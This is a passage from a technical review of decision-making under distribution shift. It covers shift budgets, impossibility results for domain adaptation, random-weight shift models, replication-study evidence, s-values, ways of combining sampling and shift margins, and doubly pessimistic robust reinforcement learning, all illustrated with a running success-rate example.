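| Method | Coverage | Observations until recovery after the abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive radius | 94.9% | 123 |
| Radius from past errors, weighted toward recent ones | 94.7% | 292 |
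| Fixed calibration | 59.3% | Never recovered |

Feedback clearly helped, and both methods that used it widened the radius after the break and narrowed it later. But the average of 94.9% does not reveal that recovery took 123 observations, which is about four months of daily data or ten years of monthly data. The figures also come from a single sequence, so they do not show how much recovery times vary.

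In another experiment, Guo tried to learn a radius suited to current conditions, which could be smaller when the forecast was reliable. One method used a neural network to predict the distribution from observed conditions, and a comparison method ignored them. Guo calibrated both for 95% coverage and tested them on 1,000 simulated tasks in each of four situations.

| Situation | Coverage using conditions | Coverage ignoring conditions |
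|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 94.7% | 95.3% |
| Conditions below the training range | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Conditions above the training range | 76.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction model deliberately wrong | 19.4% | 68.9% |
| All tasks | 70.3% | 88.8% |

The smaller radius was adequate only while the new tasks resembled the training data. Adding a safety margin raised its overall coverage to only 81.4%. The exact percentages are uncertain because Guo approximated the distance between distributions, and in a small check the approximation was off by about 25% on average. That error is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the gap between the methods is too large.

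In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) trained a model to set a daily radius for a portfolio of 20 US stocks, using data from 2018 to 2026. The learned radius rose in volatile periods and averaged 24.3, compared with 35.4 for a fixed radius. The two portfolios earned similar returns, but the learned radius covered only 75.5% of forecast errors instead of the intended 90%.

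Guo attributes the shortfall to training and selection choices that traded coverage for a smaller radius and better portfolios. Yet coverage stayed at about 75% when the training omitted either the penalty on large radii or the final tuning for portfolio performance. When the training omitted the term that rewards correct coverage, the radius shrank to 1.0, coverage fell to zero and the portfolio lost money. A change in the market between the calibration period and the test period could also produce the original shortfall.

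Learning a radius also requires examples of how far forecasts were from the true distribution. In a simulation, the researcher knows the true distribution and can measure the forecast's distance from it. Guo points out that an ordinary log from one environment does not contain that distance, so the analyst needs repeated environments, simulated tasks or an observable substitute with controlled error.

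### Drift, cycles and breaks

The size of some kinds of change is much easier to estimate from past data than that of others. Gradual drift is the easiest, because every stretch of the log contains some of it. If the drift does not speed up, a back-test gives a reasonable shift budget.

Recurring changes can make the estimated shift too large. Suppose the new option succeeds 64% of the time in summer and 60% in winter. A back-test that uses each half-year to forecast the next will be off by four points every time, although the change is predictable. The analyst can instead forecast each winter from earlier winters and use the shift budget only for the change those forecasts miss. This requires data from several complete cycles, and a log from one summer can't be used to estimate the winter rate. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal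 Drift*, suggest learning seasonal patterns and trends from data, but warn that a method using them also needs protection in case the assumed pattern is wrong.

A structural break is a sudden, lasting change, such as the one that follows a new clinical protocol. It makes most of a long log outdated at once. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks* notes that even when the whole sample is very large, the part after the break is typically much smaller.

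*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that data from before a break can still improve a forecast by reducing its variance. A success rate estimated from 100 trials since the break has a standard error of about five points. If the break moved the rate by two points, adding 1,900 earlier trials reduces the typical total error to 2.2 points, but if it moved the rate by ten, adding them increases the error to 9.6.

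Estimating the risk of future breaks requires a log that contains several past breaks. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, treat the size of each break and the time between breaks as draws from common distributions, much as a random-effects model treats sites. Their forecasts can therefore allow for new breaks before the target date. The 2004 working-paper version reports better forecasts of US Treasury bill rates than methods that ignore breaks, particularly at long horizons. A longer horizon leaves more time for a break to occur, so a 20% chance each year becomes a 67% chance of at least one break over five years.

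A log without breaks is only weak evidence that a break is unlikely. Ten years without one are consistent, at the 95% level, with a yearly chance as high as 26%, and they don't show how large a break would be. Even several past breaks help estimate the size of the next one only if it resembles them. A clinic where two protocol changes each moved the success rate by two points cannot use them to estimate the effect of a pandemic.

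## What can be learned when all labelled data come from one environment?

An analyst whose log comes from one clinic in one year cannot compare sites or years to estimate a shift. The analyst may still have unlabeled data from the target, such as the ages and diagnoses of patients at a clinic considering the new option. Without further assumptions, these data put no limit on how much worse the option could do there.

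### Two worlds with the same data

Take the earlier log in which the new option succeeded on 70% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and 60% of the cases were easy. The analyst also knows that 60% of cases at the target are easy. At least two worlds fit these facts:

- In the stable world, the option succeeds as often on each kind of case at the target as it did in the log. Its overall rate there is 62%, so adopting it is right.
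- In the changed world, the option succeeds on only 65% of easy cases at the target. Its overall rate there is 59%, so adopting it is a mistake.

The analyst's data follow the same distribution in both worlds, so any rule adopts the option with the same probability, q, in both. The rule is wrong with probability 1 − q in the stable world and q in the changed world. These probabilities add up to 1, so every rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two worlds. A larger log or more unlabeled cases from the target would not change this.

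Lower bounds have the same limit. A bound that holds in the changed world can't be above 59%, and one that holds in a third world, where the option never works at the target, can't be above zero. A useful bound therefore requires a reason to rule out the worse worlds. Outcomes from the target would supply one, but it would take about 1,600 trials there to have an 80% chance of telling 59% from 62% in a test with a 5% error rate.

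### Impossibility results for domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers call this problem domain adaptation. A learner has labeled cases from the source and unlabeled cases from the target, and must predict the target's labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make this possible:

- Covariate shift: each input has the same chance of each label in both places.
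- Similar inputs: the unlabeled cases have nearly the same distribution in both places.
- A shared good classifier: one of the classifiers available to the learner has a low error rate in both places.

Earlier work had proved that similar inputs and a shared good classifier are together enough for learning to carry over to the target. Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift cannot replace either condition. If the learner can rely only on covariate shift and one of the two, then for any learning method and any sample sizes, there are cases where some labeling of the target gives the method an error rate of at least 50% at least half the time.

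The covariate-shift assumption rules out the changed world above, but the proof still works because its inputs never repeat. They are evenly spaced points along a line. Source cases fall only on the odd-numbered points and all have the label 0. Target cases fall only on the even-numbered points, and their labels are all 0 in one world and all 1 in another. Every stretch of the line contains nearly the same share of the source cases as of the target cases, so the two input distributions are similar. Covariate shift holds in both worlds because no point occurs in both source and target, so none can have two different label probabilities. The learner cannot tell which world it is in, and its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 1.

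How much the covariate shift assumption helps therefore depends on how finely the log describes each case. With only two kinds of case, the assumption is strong. It gives the analyst the right answer if it is true, but it may well be false. If the log describes patients in such detail that no two are alike, the assumption is almost impossible to contradict, but it provides no information unless the analyst also assumes that similar patients respond similarly. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that guarantees under covariate shift require either strong prior knowledge about the task or prohibitively large samples.

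Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the source data to match the target's inputs can do harm. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all are labelled 1 except those between 0.85 and 0.95, which are labelled 0. The learner must choose a cutoff and predict 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cutoff for the source is 0.85, with an error rate of 5%. All the target's inputs lie above 0.95, so after reweighting the learner moves the cutoff to 1 and predicts 1 for every target case. The learner has the same data whether the target's labels are all 1 or all 0, but reweighting reduces the error rate on the target from 100% to zero in the first case and raises it from zero to 100% in the second.

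### Shift as many small random changes

To learn more, the analyst has to assume something about how shifts arise. Jeong and Rothenhäusler assume that shifts have no preferred direction. In their model, we divide all possible cases into many small cells of equal probability, multiply each cell's probability by an independent random weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. One cell might contain older patients with mild symptoms who recovered, and its weight might make such patients slightly more common in the log than at the target. The weights represent the combined effect of many minor accidents, such as measurement errors or recruiting people who are easy to reach.

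In this model, a single number describes the strength of the shift for every average the analyst might compute. Jeong and Rothenhäusler estimate this number from how much several estimators of the same quantity disagree. For example, an analyst might estimate a treatment's effect with several regressions that each control for different patient characteristics. If the results differ by more than sampling error can explain, the excess is evidence of shift.

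In the simplest case, there are K estimates with equal variances and uncorrelated errors. If s is the standard deviation among them, the confidence interval is

average of the estimates ± t × s/√K,

where t comes from the t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. This is the textbook interval for an average, with the estimates taking the place of individual observations.

Suppose the running example's log has 10,000 trials, with 2,000 on each of five weekdays, and the analyst has good reason to think the day should not affect success. Sampling error alone would give the five daily success rates a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 2.2 points, the one-sided margin is 2.132 × 2.2/√5 = 2.1 points instead of the usual 0.8. The lower bound falls from 61.2% to 59.9%, so the rule keeps the known option.

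The estimators must agree when there is no shift or sampling error, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler say that only scientific background knowledge can justify assuming that they do. If Monday's patients are sicker, the daily rates will differ for that reason too, and the interval will be too wide. The estimators should also be as different as possible, because nearly identical regressions would agree even with shift and sampling error.

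In simulations with eight regressions, Jeong and Rothenhäusler's intervals covered the true effect much more often than ordinary intervals did, especially with large samples and strong shifts. When one of the regressions left out a confounder, the method overestimated the shift and its intervals covered the true effect too often. They also used the method to rank seven factors by their importance for final grades, with data on 649 Portuguese students. The top-ranked factor was the same in two random halves of the data 21% of the time when each ranking combined ten regressions, compared with 10% when each used one regression chosen at random. This is evidence that combining regressions made the rankings more stable, but it doesn't show that the intervals would cover the truth at another school.

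The hardest assumption to defend concerns errors that all the estimators share. If the clinic has an unusually skilled surgeon who works every day, all five daily rates rise together and the disagreement between them stays the same. Similarly, an error shared by every reward model in an ensemble doesn't change how much the models disagree. Jeong and Rothenhäusler's model addresses this by assuming symmetry. Its random weights fall on all cells alike, so a shift in the overall rate is as strong, relative to its sampling error, as a shift in the differences between days. The disagreement can then be used to estimate the size of the shared error, but only if shifts have no preferred direction. Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this a strong assumption, though weaker than assuming no shift. They warn that if some parts of the distribution shift more than others, the intervals may be too narrow or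 too wide.

### Estimating the shift from unlabeled target cases

Unlabeled cases from the target allow a more direct estimate. Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, apply the random-weight model to a source sample of size n_s and a target sample of size n_t. Let f be any number that depends on one case's inputs and outcome, such as a patient's age, or 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A distributional central limit theorem then states that the average of f in the source sample minus its average in the target sample is approximately normal, with mean zero and variance

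(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ_dist²) × Var(f).

The terms 1/n_s and 1/n_t are the ordinary sampling errors of the two averages. The term δ_dist² is the squared strength of the shift, and neither a larger log nor a larger target sample reduces it. (In the proof, the number of cells grows along with the samples to keep the three terms comparable in size.)

The shift term follows from the model in a few steps. Suppose there are J cells and the weights Wⱼ have mean 1. Cell j has probability 1/J at the source and about Wⱼ/J at the target. The true average of f therefore changes by about the sum of

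(Wⱼ − 1) × (fⱼ − average of f)/J

over all the cells, where fⱼ is the value of f in cell j. The weights are independent, so the variances of these pieces add up to Var(W)/J × Var(f), and δ_dist² = Var(W)/J. The total is approximately normal because it is a sum of many small independent pieces.

In the running example, the outcome of a trial has a standard deviation of 0.485. If δ_dist is 0.062, the success rate typically shifts by 0.062 × 0.485 = 0.03, or three percentage points. Jin and Rothenhäusler interpret 1/(1/n_s + δ_dist²) as the effective size of the source sample. With 10,000 logged trials, this size is about 250, and even an unlimited log would be equivalent to only about 260 trials from the target.

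Because δ_dist is the same for every f, the analyst can estimate it from inputs alone:

1. Choose a number of roughly uncorrelated input features, such as age, blood pressure and distance from the clinic.
2. For each feature, take the difference between its source and target averages, square it and divide by the feature's variance.
3. Average the results over all the features.
4. Subtract 1/n_s and 1/n_t, and replace a negative result with zero.

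Jin and Rothenhäusler solve an equation that also allows a feature's variance to differ between the two places. When the variances are equal, solving it amounts to these steps.

Suppose the log has 10,000 cases, the target sample has 2,000, and the averages of 20 features typically differ between the two by 0.07 standard deviations. Then δ_dist² is 0.0049 − 0.0001 − 0.0005 = 0.0043, and the success rate should typically shift by about 3.2 percentage points. This calculation uses no outcomes from the target. Its precision depends on the number of features, much as the precision of τ depends on the number of environments. Even with uncorrelated features and a shift much larger than the sampling error, the estimate of δ_dist² has a typical relative error of √(2/L) for L features, which is 32% for 20 features and 63% for five.

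This does not contradict the two-worlds argument, because the random-weight model makes the changed world improbable, not impossible. If 20 features have almost the same averages in both places, a large change in outcomes is very unlikely under the model. But a new protocol or a resistant strain of bacteria can change outcomes without changing who comes to the clinic, and then the estimate from inputs is far too low.

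Some differences between places are systematic. For example, a hospital may specialize in older patients. Jin and Rothenhäusler therefore extend the model so that a few features shift systematically and everything else shifts at random. They reweight the source data only for the systematic features, because reweighting for every small difference would fit noise. They flag a feature as systematic when its average differs by much more than the random shift implies. They also prove that when the shift is purely random, estimates that match the target's inputs exactly have at least as much variance as estimates that pool inputs from both places.

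On three real multi-site datasets, Jin and Rothenhäusler's estimates had lower average squared errors than standard reweighting, and their intervals had better coverage where adjusting for covariates alone left coverage too low. They advise readers to treat the practical tools as heuristic, because the theory does not account for choices such as picking the systematic features from the same data.

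### Evidence from 680 replication studies

The most extensive test of whether inputs predict the size of a conditional shift comes from psychology. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Ying Jin, Naoki Egami and Dominik Rothenhäusler analyzed 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. The studies came from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments as closely as they could. Many Labs 1 had 36 sites and tested well-known findings, such as the effect of describing a choice in terms of gains or losses. The Pipeline project tested hypotheses about moral judgment in 29 populations.

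For each hypothesis and every pair of sites, the researchers treated one site as the source and the other as the target. They used all the data from the source but only participants' characteristics from the target, such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. From these they computed a 95% prediction interval for the effect the target site would report and checked it against the actual result.

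| Method | Assumption about the target | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | Same distribution as the source | Too low |
| Covariate adjustment, by two methods | Only participants' recorded characteristics differ | Too low, and sometimes lower than with no adjustment |
| Covariate shift as a limit | Conditional shift is no larger than covariate shift | At least 95% for most hypotheses |
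| Worst case | Divergence is within a budget taken from all the site pairs | At least 95%, but with much wider intervals |

Adjusting for participants' characteristics did not reliably bring the estimates closer to the target's result. It sometimes reduced coverage because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. In earlier welfare-to-work experiments, which the study cites, differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. Conditional shift is therefore too large to ignore even when laboratories follow a common protocol.

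Although covariate shift did not explain the conditional shift, it did predict its size. To compare the two, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler put both on a scale of standard deviations:

covariate shift = root-mean-square difference between the two sites' average characteristics, each in standard deviations;

conditional shift = difference in the effect that remains after covariate adjustment, divided by the standard deviation of the part of the data that the characteristics do not explain.

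For most pairs of sites, the conditional shift was smaller than the covariate shift. Pairs with larger covariate shifts tended to have larger conditional shifts, and both were usually larger between an American site and a foreign one than between two American sites. The pattern disappeared or became much less useful with other measures that lacked this scaling or were numerically unstable.

This suggests a simple interval for the target, centered on the covariate-adjusted estimate and extending in each direction by the covariate shift times the standard deviation of the unexplained part. These are the intervals in the table's third row. When the researchers also had data on other hypotheses from the same sites, they could estimate the usual ratio of conditional to covariate shift instead of assuming that it was at most 1. Coverage was then close to 95%, and the intervals were almost as short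 as those based on the true ratios.

The random-weight model helps explain why the limit of 1 worked, but the explanation depends on the studies being mostly randomized experiments. Much of the variance in an estimated treatment effect comes from randomly assigning participants to groups, and a shift in the population does not change that assignment. Suppose the experimenters assign half the participants to each of two options, both options succeed 60% of the time, and a person's outcomes under the two options are independent. Differences between people then account for only a fifth of the relevant variance. In this example, with many covariates and a shift much larger than sampling error, the conditional shift is typically 0.45 times the covariate shift and is the larger of the two about 2.5% of the time.

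A single success rate, as in the running example, has no such protection. Under the same model, its conditional shift is typically as large as the covariate shift and exceeds it about 32% of the time. In this case, an analyst should therefore treat the covariate shift as the standard deviation of the conditional shift, not as an upper limit.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler restrict their conclusions to settings like these projects, where people try to keep conditions the same and any remaining differences are unintended. Their model may not fit if one site deliberately recruits students and another recruits middle-aged people, or if researchers change the experimental materials. If researchers make the recorded characteristics identical across sites, the covariate shift is zero and can't be used to learn about the conditional shift. The analyst in the two worlds is in this position, since 60%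 of cases are easy in both places. Jin et al. say that in such situations the analyst may have to fall back on a worst-case analysis with an assumed amount of shift.

They tried the method on one collection outside this scope, with four hypotheses and 13 groups of participants that the original researchers had chosen to be different. The covariate shift was again usually larger than the conditional shift, this time by a wide margin, so the intervals had enough coverage but were wider than necessary. A likely reason is that researchers who look for diverse groups choose them by visible characteristics, which increases the covariate shift more than the conditional shift. A hospital that adopts a new treatment may keep the same kinds of patients but change how staff carry out the treatment, which would increase the conditional shift more.

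### Variation within the log

An analyst with no data from the target can still examine how much results vary between kinds of cases in the log. Cauchois and colleagues use this variation to choose the size of an ambiguity set for prediction intervals. They reason that a future population may resemble some part of the present one, so intervals should work for every sizable subgroup. Such intervals will also work for any mixture of those subgroups.

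The main version of the method works as follows:

1. Choose the smallest share of cases that a subgroup may contain, such as 10%.
2. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. A direction is a weighted combination of inputs, such as age plus twice the blood pressure.
3. For each direction, consider all subgroups whose values on it fall between two limits, and find the one in which the intervals miss most often.
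4. Widen the intervals until even this worst subgroup has 95% coverage in most directions.
5. Find the largest divergence from the logged data at which the widened intervals would still have 95% coverage, and use it as the radius.

The conversion in the last step is short if we use the chi-squared divergence. Suppose the widened intervals cover a share b of all logged cases. A shift of divergence ρ can reduce that share to b − √(ρb(1 − b)) at worst. Setting this equal to 0.95 gives

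ρ = (b − 0.95)²/(b(1 − b)).

If the analyst has to widen the intervals until they cover 98% of the log, the radius is 0.03²/(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.046.

The subgroups differ only in their inputs, so the analyst sets the radius from covariate shifts alone. The intervals also protect against any conditional shift that changes the distribution of prediction errors by a divergence no larger than that radius. Cauchois and colleagues prove that coverage holds, apart from a small correction for sample size, whenever the true divergence is within the radius.

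They call their way of choosing the radius "well-motivated, but still heuristic" because no theorem connects the variation in the current data to the size of a future shift. The result also depends heavily on the smallest subgroup allowed. In the running example, if a subgroup may contain as little as 40% of the log, the worst one is all the hard cases, with a success rate of 50%. If it must contain at least half the log, the worst one also includes some easy cases, and its rate is 54%. Both allowances would cover the drop to 59% in the changed world, but the analyst would get the same allowances in a world where the rate fell to 40%, which neither would cover.

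In a faster version, the analyst replaces the random directions with a single one, found by regressing the size of the prediction errors on the inputs. Cauchois and colleagues call this heuristic too. The regression gives the worst direction only under strong conditions, for instance when errors grow steadily along one direction and the inputs are symmetrically distributed.

### How small a shift would reverse the decision?

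Stability analysis avoids having to estimate the shift. The analyst instead calculates the smallest shift that would change the decision, and then judges whether such a shift is plausible. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022), in *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, describe a measure of this kind, the s-value. It is

s = exp(−D),

where D is the smallest KL divergence from the source at which the quantity of interest changes sign. An s-value near 0 means that only a very large shift could reverse the finding, and a value near 1 means that a small one could.

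In the running example, the quantity of interest is the new option's lead over 60%. The lead disappears when the success rate falls from 62% to 60%, so

D = 0.60 × ln(0.60/0.62) + 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.38) = 0.0008,

and the s-value is 0.999. For small changes, D is roughly the squared lead divided by twice the variance of the outcome. Even if the new option succeeded 70% of the time, D would be only 0.023 and the s-value 0.98. The s-value is therefore more useful for comparing decisions than as a grade for a single one.

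Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann point out that no finding holds under every possible shift. They recommend also calculating the smallest shift that would reverse the finding when only one variable's distribution changes and the distribution of everything else, given that variable, stays the same. If only the share of easy cases can change, it has to fall from 60% to 50% before the new option loses its lead. The same approach works for changes in the success rate on one kind of case.

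| What changes | Value in the log | Value at which the lead disappears | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate, for any reason | 62% | 60% | 0.0008 |
| Success on easy cases | 70% | 66.7% | 0.0016 |
| Success on hard cases | 50% | 45% | 0.0020 |
| Share of easy cases | 60% | 50% | 0.020 |

Measured by D, the decision is about 24 times as stable against a change in the mix of cases as against an arbitrary shift. The thresholds in the third column are probably more useful to a decision-maker than the divergences. A manager at the target can count easy cases before adopting the option, and doctors may have an informed opinion on whether success on easy cases could be three points lower there.

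A divergence of 0.0008 means that the choice depends on a difference too small to notice in ordinary use. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about 3,600 outcomes from the target. Collecting more source data does not make the decision more stable, because D depends on the size of the lead, not the number of trials. The calculation also treats the observed 62% as the true source rate. If the true rate is 61%, D is only about 0.0002, so the analyst has to allow for sampling error separately.

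The decision-maker cannot tell from the number how likely such a shift is, or whether the rate is more likely to fall than to rise. The number depends only on the log, so it is the same in the stable world and the changed one. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann suggest putting such values in context by comparing them with divergences between real datasets, such as surveys from different countries or separate batches of an experiment.

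The divergence needed to reverse a decision has to be compared with the divergence produced by the same kind of change. The divergence between groups of Michigan cities is up to about 0.2, but it covers every difference between voters, and almost any choice between two similar options would look far too fragile by that standard. A fairer benchmark is the divergence of about 0.002 that matches the spread in success rates between sites in the earlier example. This is more than twice the divergence needed to reverse the decision.

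## How should the two allowances be combined in one decision rule?

An analyst with n logged trials and a shift budget has two allowances to subtract from the observed success rate, one for sampling error and one for shift. Subtracting both in full protects against the worst combination of the two. If the shift is random and as likely to help as to hurt, the two errors will sometimes cancel, so a smaller margin is enough.

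### Adding the margins

Suppose the observed rate exceeds the source's true rate by at most r_n, and the source's true rate exceeds the target's by at most η. The observed rate then exceeds the target's by at most r_n + η, so

lower bound = observed rate − r_n − η.

If η is a firm limit on the shift, the bound fails only when the estimation radius is too small, so the failure probability is still α. If η is only 95% reliable and α is 5%, the two failure probabilities add up to 10%, and the guarantee drops to 90% unless the analyst knows more about the errors.

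Long and colleagues prove a version of this rule for prediction errors. They look for a threshold that a new error will stay below with, say, 90% probability. They measure the shift by the farthest that any part of the error distribution has to move between source and target. If no part moves by more than η, the share of target errors below t + η is at least the share of source errors below t, whatever t is. The threshold for the target is therefore

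90% quantile of the logged errors + r_n + η.

The researchers tested the rule on 49,787 recorded trajectories from nuScenes, a driving dataset. A simple model predicted each vehicle's position six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. They calibrated the threshold on 1,000 trajectories of straight driving and applied it to turns. Without any allowance, the threshold was 20.3 meters and covered only 66.9% of turns. Adding an estimation radius and a shift budget of 8 meters raised the threshold to 31.5 meters and coverage to 92.3%.

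That budget was too small. The 90% quantile of the errors was 20.2 meters for straight driving and 29.7 meters for turns, a difference of 9.5 meters, so the theorem's condition did not hold. Coverage exceeded 90% only because the estimation allowance added about three more meters. With a much larger calibration sample, that allowance would approach zero, the threshold would approach 28.2 meters, and coverage on turns would fall below 90%.

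The budget also depends on the kind of shift. The researchers found that the 90% quantile differed by only 0.2 meters between Boston and Singapore, so almost all of an 8-meter budget would have been unnecessary.

Distance is a poor measure of shift for a success-or-failure outcome, because any outcome that changes moves the full distance from 1 to 0. The analyst can instead limit the share of cases that change. In the running example, a budget of three points allows 3% of all cases to turn from successes into failures.

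In *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022), Bennouna and Van Parys combine several such limits in one ambiguity set, with separate parameters for noise in the records, misspecification (data from a somewhat different distribution) and statistical error. An analyst can therefore reduce the allowance for statistical error as data accumulate without changing the others.

Chan and colleagues study a set with two of these parameters. It contains every distribution that the analyst can reach from the logged one by first moving within a small KL divergence and then moving a limited share of the probability anywhere. With 8,000 trials and α = 0.05, a divergence of ln(1/0.05)/8,000 = 0.00037 allows the success rate to fall from 62% to 60.7%. Moving another 3% of the probability lowers it to 57.7%. They prove that no smaller set that varies continuously with the data gives the same guarantee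 in large samples.

### Adding the variances

Now suppose the shift is random, with mean zero and standard deviation s, and is independent of the sampling error. The variances then add up:

margin = 1.645 × √(σ²/n + s²).

This is Jin and Rothenhäusler's formula without the term for a target sample, because the analyst wants to estimate the target's true rate. The table compares the rules for 8,000 trials from one environment and a shift with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points. The rule that adds margins uses a budget of 1.645 × 3.1 = 5.1 points.

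| Rule | Margin (points) | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 0.9 | 0.611 |
| Add the variances | 5.2 | 0.568 |
| Add the margins | 6.0 | 0.560 |

The analyst keeps the known option under either shift allowance. If both errors are normal, adding the variances gives a bound that holds 95% of the time, while adding the margins gives one that holds about 97% of the time.

The two rules differ more in how much extra data reduces the margin. An unlimited log would reduce it from 6.0 to 5.1 points if the analyst adds margins, but only from 5.2 to 5.1 if the analyst adds variances. Someone who plans data collection by adding margins will therefore expect too much from a larger log. The relative difference between the rules is largest when the two allowances are equal. At about 260 trials, each allowance is 5.1 points, and the combined margin is 10.2 points when margins are added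 and 7.2 when variances are added.

It is easy to use τ in the formula where s belongs. If source and target are both random draws from environments with spread τ, the shift between them has a standard deviation s of √2 × τ, which is the earlier formula τ√(1 + 1/m) with one logged environment (m = 1). With a τ of 3.1 points, s is 4.4 points and the lower bound falls to 54.7%. An s of 3.1 points would be right if τ were 2.2 points, or if the log averaged over so many environments that their deviations canceled out.

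Adding variances suits a shift that has many small, unrelated causes. Adding margins is safer when the analyst knows only a limit on the shift's size, or when someone can steer the shift, as a fraudster can by adapting to a detection system.

A predictable change needs separate treatment. If past data suggest that the rate will fall by one point before people use the option, the analyst should subtract that point in full and add variances only for the remaining uncertainty. In the running example, this gives 62 − 1 − 5.2 = 55.8%.

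For the random part of a shift, Jin and Rothenhäusler also use unlabeled target cases. A model predicts outcomes for the source cases and the target cases, and the analyst takes a weighted average of the two sets of predictions, with a correction based on the source outcomes. If the model is accurate, the variance is smallest when the source predictions have a weight of

(1/n_t)/(1/n_s + 1/n_t + δ_dist²).

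With 8,000 logged cases, 2,000 target cases and a δ_dist of 0.062, that weight is 0.11, so the average depends mostly on the target cases. In the running example, this reduces the typical error only from 3.06 to 3.00 points, because the only recorded input is whether a case is easy or hard, which explains about 4% of the variance in outcomes.

### More trials or more environments?

A log's effective sample size, the number of target trials it is worth, follows from setting σ²/n_eff equal to σ²/n + s²:

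n_eff = 1/(1/n + s²/σ²).

However large n is, n_eff stays below σ²/s². With s at 3.1 points, this is 0.25/0.00096, the ceiling of about 260 trials found earlier.

| Logged trials from one environment | Equivalent trials from the target |
|---|---|
| 100 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 206 |
| 8,000 | 252 |
| 1,000,000 | 260 |

The first thousand trials provide about four-fifths of the information about the target that can be obtained from the environment. Extending the log from 8,000 trials to a million adds only as much information as eight outcomes from the target would.

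Whether it is better to collect data from new environments depends on where people will use the option. Suppose the environments, including the target, are random draws with a τ of 3.1 points. For a decision about one new site, the ceiling is 130 trials' worth of information with one logged environment. It rises only to 260 with an unlimited number, because the new site's own deviation remains. Only outcomes from the site itself can raise it further. For a decision about all sites on average, there is no ceiling, and each additional environment contributes up to 260 trials' worth of information.

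An analyst who is planning for the average over all sites can also work out how many trials to run at each one. With m sites and k trials per site, the variance of the estimate is (τ² + σ²/k)/m. If opening a site costs as much as c trials, the total cost is m(c + k). For a given budget, the variance is smallest when

k = (σ/τ) × √c.

If opening a site costs as much as 100 trials, the best number of trials per site is about 160. For the price of eight sites with 1,000 trials each, the analyst could run 33 sites with 165 trials each. The standard error would fall from 1.2 to 0.9 points, even with about a third fewer trials in total. With an observed average of 62%, the lower bound would rise from 59.7% to 60.5%, which is high enough under the rule to adopt the new option for general use.

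### Double pessimism in reinforcement learning

When a policy makes several decisions in a row, a change in the environment can also lead it into states that the log rarely covers. Blanchet and colleagues handle both problems with what they call double pessimism. They use a robust Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state may differ from those that produced the log, within a robust set that the analyst specifies. The method has two stages:

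1. Estimate the next-state probabilities from the log, and form a confidence region of all models close enough to the estimate. The region shrinks as the log grows.
2. Surround each model in the region with its robust set, whose size does not depend on the log. Find each policy's lowest value over all the models in all these sets, and choose the policy for which this value is highest.

The confidence region allows for estimation error, and the robust set allows for a changed environment.

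Shi and Chi replace the confidence region with a penalty, so that the algorithm can work backward from the last step as standard pessimistic value iteration does. For each state and action, it first finds the lowest average value of the next state over all distributions within a KL divergence η of the estimated one. This worst case is the highest value, over all positive λ, of

−λ ln E[exp(−V/λ)] − λη,

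where V is the pessimistic value of the next state and E is the average under the estimated probabilities. The first term has the same form as the pessimistic reward that Hahami and colleagues derived for language models. The algorithm then adds the immediate reward and subtracts a penalty proportional to

(H/η)/√(N × p_min),

where N is the number of records for that state and action and p_min is the smallest positive estimated probability of any next state. The penalty depends on p_min because the worst case gives extra weight to bad next states, and the log may contain few examples of them.

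In the earlier two-visit example, a drug led to improvement in 60 of 100 patients, and the pessimistic values were 0.75 for improved patients and 0.30 for the others, so the drug's estimated value was 0.57. If the robust set lets the chance of improvement fall by ten percentage points, the worst-case value is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.525, which is 0.045 lower. Subtracting the simplified penalty of 0.10 for estimation uncertainty leaves 0.425. With 10,000 records and the same proportions, that penalty would shrink to 0.01, but the 0.045 deducted for a changed environment would not change.

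Blanchet and colleagues prove that the learned policy's worst-case value over the robust set approaches the best achievable worst-case value, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. Shi and Chi prove a similar result. If the set contains the target, the policy's value on the target is at least its worst-case value. But both theorems take the set as given, so more data bring the policy closer to the best one for the analyst's chosen set even if that set excludes the target.

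Both papers let the next-state probabilities vary but keep the rewards fixed, so their sets do not cover a treatment whose immediate reward declines. A KL set also excludes any next state with an estimated probability of zero, so if a side effect never appeared in the log, no value of η will make the algorithm account for it.

A larger set also requires a more varied log. These guarantees hold only if the log covers the states that the best robust policy would reach in each environment in the set, including those it would reach only after conditions had changed.

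### Choosing a radius for the target

A large radius protects against large shifts but can lead to an unnecessarily cautious decision when the shift is small. Li and colleagues derive a bound that includes both effects. The decision's excess loss at the target, compared with the best possible decision there, is at most the sum of four terms:

- L times the distance from the target to the ball of radius r around the source, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. This term falls as r grows, and reaches zero once the ball contains the target.
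- The amount by which the source's best decision gets worse if the worst distribution in the ball replaces the source. This term rises with r.
- The lowest achievable loss at the source minus the lowest at the target, which does not depend on r.
- A sampling error that shrinks like 1/√n.

The bound is lowest when the radius r equals the size of the shift. Until the ball reaches the target, increasing r by a small amount h reduces the first term by Lh and raises the second by at most Lh. After that, only the second term changes.

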